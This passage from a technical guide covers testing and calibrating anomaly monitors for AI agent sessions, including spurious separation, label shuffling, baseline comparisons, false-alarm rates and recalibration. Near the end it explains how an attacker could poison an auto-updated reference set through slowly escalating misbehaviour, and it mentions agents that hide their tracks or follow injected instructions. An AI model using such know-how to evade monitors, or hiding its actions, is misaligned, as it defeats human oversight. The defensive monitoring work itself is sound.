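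| Hubs in the reference set | A few reference vectors are neighbours of many queries | Mutual proximity, or inverted softmax with a fixed bank | The bank may not match live queries, and the empty centre may still look normal |
| Empty centre | Some queries score lower than any normal case | Add an alarm for unusually low scores | Both alarms must share the false-alarm limit |

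## Testing whether a separation is real

A high AUROC can come from spurious separation. Before they trust an alarm, a monitor's builders can run a series of checks to rule out many of the causes of spurious separation.

### Measure the geometry of the reference set

The builders should start by measuring the mean cosine of random pairs, the share of variance in the leading directions, the spread of vector lengths and the hubness measures described earlier. Unusual values suggest what to look for, but they don't prove the monitor fails. If a few reference vectors dominate the neighbour lists, someone should read the sessions behind them, which may be blank or templated logs. If one coordinate holds much of the variance, the builders can check whether it tracks text length.

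Intrinsic dimension looks like a useful addition, since distance concentration and hubness both depend on it. But hubs can distort the estimate itself, as Quemy (2026) found in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*. A common estimator, TwoNN, uses the distances $r_{i,1}$ and $r_{i,2}$ from each of $N$ points to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours:

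$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln\left(r_{i,2}/r_{i,1}\right)}.$$

In ten dimensions, the logarithm of the ratio of the second neighbour's distance to the first's averages 0.1, so the second neighbour is typically about 10 per cent farther away than the first. In 100 dimensions, it is about 1 per cent farther.

If we add a few very short vectors near the origin, they become hubs, like the generic log in the earlier example. The two nearest neighbours of an ordinary vector are then both short vectors at nearly the same distance, so the logarithm is close to zero and the estimate rises sharply, although the ordinary vectors haven't moved.

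Quemy tested this on the tables where language models store one vector per vocabulary token, estimating intrinsic dimension with TwoNN and a related estimator based on five neighbours. Removing the shortest 10 per cent of vectors cut the five-neighbour estimate by 41 to 90 per cent in eight of eleven models. Removing a random 10 per cent instead raised it by 6 to 10 per cent in the same eight. For the smallest Pythia model, removing the shortest vectors cut the estimate from 27 to 10, and putting back a random quarter of them raised it to 26.

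The hub also created a false trend. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki, 2025) reported estimates for Pythia that rise with model size. Quemy reproduced the rise, from 27 at 160 million parameters to 122 at 12 billion, but without the shortest vectors the estimates ranged only from 10 to 17. Scaling all the vectors to length one gave almost the same result for Pythia as removing the shortest ones. Scaling failed for GLM-4.7, where it raised the estimate from 71 to 90. In that model, 485 vectors of almost zero length all pointed the same way, so scaling moved them to nearly the same point, which acted as a new hub.

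A builder who trusts an inflated estimate of intrinsic dimension might replace the encoder when deleting some blank logs would be enough. It is safer to compute the estimate three times: on all the vectors, on all but the shortest tenth, and on all the vectors scaled to length one. A large difference among the results suggests a hub of short vectors. The same bias could explain part of the correlation that Radovanović and colleagues found between hubness and estimated intrinsic dimension, but not the results of their shuffling experiment.

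### Score fresh normal cases

Next, the builders should take two sets of normal cases that played no part in fitting the monitor or setting its threshold, treat one set as misbehaving, and compute the AUROC. It should be close to 0.5. With 500 cases in each set, chance produces a standard deviation of about 0.02, so a value of 0.6 needs an explanation. Perhaps some of the supposedly held-out cases were in the fitting data, or ordinary traffic has changed since the builders collected them. Until they find the cause, a similar AUROC for cases of real misbehavior is only weak evidence that the monitor detects misbehavior.

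### Match the two groups

The normal and misbehaving cases should be similar in length, topic, source and format. To match length, the builders can sort the cases into length bands and draw as many normal cases as misbehaving ones from each band.

Matching prompts by length isn't enough to show that a separation is real. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) studied classifiers that use a model's activations to tell test prompts from ordinary requests. When the two kinds were matched across 30 length bands, a classifier labelled 98.8 per cent of benchmark questions as tests and none of the ordinary requests. But when a language model rewrote ordinary requests in benchmark formats, such as multiple choice, the classifier labelled 94.5 per cent of the rewritten requests as tests.

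Training on all four combinations of purpose and format cut that error to 7.2 per cent, but the informal test prompts all came from one collection of dialogues, so the new classifier may have learned to recognize the collection. This problem is common in the field. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) evaluates detectors of malicious prompts on datasets that include six with only malicious prompts and five with only benign ones. Testing on a dataset left out of training shows whether a classifier has just learned to recognize datasets. For an anomaly monitor, the simplest remedy is to have the same people or the same model produce both the normal and the misbehaving cases.

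Matching harmful and legitimate requests by topic can be the hardest test of a separation. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) paired harmful requests with legitimate ones on the same topic and in similar wording. Scores based on the activations of five models had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on standard datasets but only 0.701 to 0.860 on 70 such pairs. Thresholds meant to catch about 95 per cent of harmful requests also flagged between 69 and 99 per cent of the legitimate ones. The scores still contained a signal, since the harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83 to 93 per cent of pairs, but they varied so much from topic to topic that no single threshold could separate harmful requests from legitimate ones well.

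If AUROC drops to 0.5 after matching, the original separation was probably spurious, unless misbehaviour itself changes the matched feature. An agent that hides its tracks may take extra steps, for instance, and matching on length would then remove real evidence. If AUROC stays high, the matched feature can't explain the separation. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), for example, a detector of unsupported statements had an AUROC between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four quarters of the length distribution. Its AUROC was 0.865 for the longest tenth, but that figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 31 cases.

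### Shuffle the labels

The builders should then keep the scores fixed, shuffle the labels "normal" and "misbehaving" at random within each matched group, and recompute AUROC, repeating this several thousand times. If many of the shuffled labellings give an AUROC at least as high as the real one, the separation may be luck. If almost none do, luck is an unlikely explanation, but confounding is still possible. Matching comes first because a score that only measures length will pass this test whenever the misbehaving sessions are longer.

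If the builders used labels to choose a layer or a setting, they must repeat that choice each time they shuffle the labels. With 20 misbehaving and 200 normal cases, the AUROC of a useless score varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Someone who tries 32 unrelated useless scores and keeps the best should expect an AUROC of about 0.64.

Shuffling can also test whether a monitor points to the right part of a case. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) studied detectors that mark suspicious areas in product photographs. On one type of image, a detector raised an alarm and marked the defect in 68.7 per cent of defective products. When Deng compared its marks with the defects in other photographs, the figure was still 68.0 per cent. The marks therefore give almost no information about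 where the defect in a particular photograph lies. Similarly, if misbehaviour usually comes near the end of a session, a monitor could look accurate just by highlighting late steps.

### Compare with simpler scores

A monitor should beat scores that could recognize misbehaviour only by accident. The easiest to compute are the length of the vector and the length of the text, testing both high and low values as the sign of misbehaviour. Text length can be surprisingly predictive. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of false statements in AI descriptions of chest X-rays, it predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.843, compared with 0.858 for a model that also used the AI's confidence and the type of question. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that simple length statistics often matched or beat more sophisticated hallucination detectors.

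A word-count classifier needs separate labelled cases for training and testing. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) used an 80/20 split to check methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. The classifier has no access to the model, so it can only use differences between the texts. *Leak It* (2026) later tested such a classifier and reported an AUROC of 0.970 on one popular benchmark for this task and 0.646 on a benchmark that doesn't separate training texts from other texts by date.

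*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison for detectors of malicious prompts. Classifiers trained on activations were more than 98 per cent accurate on data similar to their training data, but classifiers that used only word counts reached 84 to 100 per cent. Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts and kept the sentence structure, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The activation classifiers still flagged 63 to 92 per cent of these harmless prompts. When the team also paraphrased the harmless prompts, the classifiers flagged at most 17 per cent.

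If word counts do as well as the monitor, the monitor may still be detecting something real, because some misbehaviour is visible in the words. But the test gives no evidence that the embedding adds anything. The comparison is fair only if both methods use the same training examples, as they did in the tests of harm monitors by Mishra and colleagues.

### Repeat with another encoder

A signal that appears with only one encoder may come from a peculiarity of that encoder, such as a rogue dimension. In Deng's data on one type of industrial image, a detector built on the encoder DINOv2 located defects more often than in the shuffled comparison, by 26 percentage points, but the margin was only 2 points with another encoder. On photographs of magnetic tiles, the signal appeared with two different encoders, with margins of 20 and 23 points.

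When two encoders disagree, the builders can remove the dominant directions from the embeddings with the stronger signal and score the cases again. If the signal vanishes, they need to find out what those directions represent. If it survives, the other encoder may have discarded the relevant information. Even when the encoders agree, the separation may not be real, because both can respond to the same difference in length or format.

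### Count false alarms in each group

An acceptable average false-alarm rate can hide a group that the monitor flags far more often than the rest. Suppose 95 per cent of normal sessions are in English, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent, and the other 5 per cent are in other languages, with a rate of 10.5 per cent. The overall rate is 1 per cent, but more than half of the false alarms come from the non-English sessions.

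*Not Safe for All* (2026) documents a similar problem in safety filters for image generators, which reacted to some English dialects instead of the prompt's request. A control with a comparable amount of misspelling indicated that dialect, not just unusual text, was responsible. The filters also protected dialect speakers less, so misses should be broken down by dialect too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recommends publishing the rates of both false alarms and misses for every language and dialect.

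The builders should also repeat the matching within each group. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) replaced unrelated harmless prompts with ones that resembled the harmful prompts. For one model, this lowered AUROC by 0.003 in English but by 0.276 in languages with little training data. A test with only unrelated harmless prompts would have missed nearly all of the gap between English and those languages.

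### Rare misbehaviour and false alarms

A monitor can pass every check so far and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 sessions involve misbehaviour, and the monitor catches 61 per cent of them at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the same rates as the best image detector in the section on whitening:

| Sessions | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 misbehaving | 61 | 39 |
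| 999,900 normal | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 61 of 10,060 alarms are correct, a precision of 0.6 per cent. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict misbehaviour, gives the general formula. If $\pi$ is the share of cases that involve misbehaviour, $t$ the share of those that the monitor catches and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

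In a test with equal numbers of normal and misbehaving cases, the same monitor would have 98 per cent precision. For this reason, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids the F1 score and reports the share of attacks caught at a fixed false-alarm rate.

Even if the monitor caught every misbehaving session, its precision would rise only to 1 per cent. For half the alarms to be correct at the current detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.006 per cent, or one normal session in 16,000. A less accurate monitor can still be useful if its alarms go to an inexpensive second check, such as a language model that reads the transcript.

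The false-alarm rate must also be calculated for the unit a reviewer has to examine, such as a whole session. If a monitor scores each step of a session separately and flags 5 per cent of normal steps, a normal session with ten independent steps has a 40 per cent chance of at least one alarm. Gao (2026) makes this point in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* and tests activation monitors on an AI agent exposed to prompt injections, with ten attempts at each task. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to flag safe attempts in 5 per cent of tasks, it detected none of the 38 tasks in which the agent carried out the attacker's instruction.

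### How many normal cases a threshold needs

If the true false-alarm rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no alarms in $m$ independent normal cases is $(1-f)^m$. With $m = 3{,}000$ and $f = 0.1$ per cent, that chance is just under 5 per cent. Zero alarms in 3,000 cases therefore supports a rate below about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Solving $(1-f)^m \leq 0.05$ gives the minimum number of cases:

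$$m \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)} \approx \frac{3}{f}.$$

| False-alarm rate to verify | Cases needed if none is flagged | Cases needed if one is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Builders should plan for a test larger than these minimums, because a monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05 per cent has only a 22 per cent chance of raising no alarm in 3,000 normal cases. Verifying the rate of 0.006 per cent from the previous example would take about 49,000 normal cases without an alarm. Builders who want a separate guarantee for each group of users need the same number of cases from each group.

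Deng uses this formula both to set thresholds and to check them. If the threshold is the highest score among 2,995 normal cases, we can be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 0.1 per cent. A conformal threshold requires only 999 cases for this target, but it gives a weaker assurance, because the actual rate exceeds 0.1 per cent for 37 per cent of possible held-out sets.

The normal cases used to set a threshold must be independent and come from the traffic that will be monitored. A thousand sessions from one customer's automated script may provide little more evidence than a single session. Gao had only 23 independent normal cases for one benchmark, too few to support even a 10 per cent false-alarm target, and so set no threshold. A threshold set with statistical confidence can still exceed its target. In one of Deng's tests, a threshold with a target of 10 per cent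 flagged 12.3 per cent of normal images, while two others set in the same way flagged about 5 per cent.

### When to recalibrate

A new encoder or input format can change every score, so it calls for a new threshold. A change in the mix of users can matter just as much, even if no individual score changes. In the example with two language groups, if sessions in other languages grow from 5 to 20 per cent of the total, the overall false-alarm rate rises from 1 to 2.5 per cent.

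Collecting more calibration cases from the old mix doesn't correct the false-alarm rate. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) describes a detector whose calibration data differed from the data it later scored. Its false-alarm rate stayed near 8.7 per cent, against a target of 5 per cent, however large the calibration set grew. Weighting the calibration cases to resemble the new data restored the target rate, but reaching the same smallest p-value then took about twice as many cases. For a monitor, it is simpler to calibrate on recent normal sessions from the new mix.

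Updating the reference set automatically is risky. In the example with a million sessions, the monitor missed 39 misbehaving ones. If its builders add all unflagged traffic to the reference set, they add those 39 as well. If the 39 resemble one another, the next session of that kind will have dozens of close neighbours, so its nearest-neighbour score with $k = 10$ will fall in the normal range. An attacker could exploit this by starting with mild misbehaviour and escalating slowly. Fitting a covariance to the same traffic would also hide repeated misbehaviour, as described earlier.

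Calibrating on unflagged traffic also lowers the threshold. That traffic excludes the highest-scoring 1 per cent of normal cases, so a new threshold that flags 1 per cent of the remainder flags about 2 per cent of all normal cases. After nine such updates, the false-alarm rate is nearly 10 per cent.

The builders can avoid both problems by drawing a random sample from all traffic, including flagged sessions, and having people review it before it enters the reference or calibration set. They should also keep a fixed set of known misbehaviour and score it after every update. If those scores fall relative to the threshold, the latest additions have probably made the monitor miss something it used to catch.
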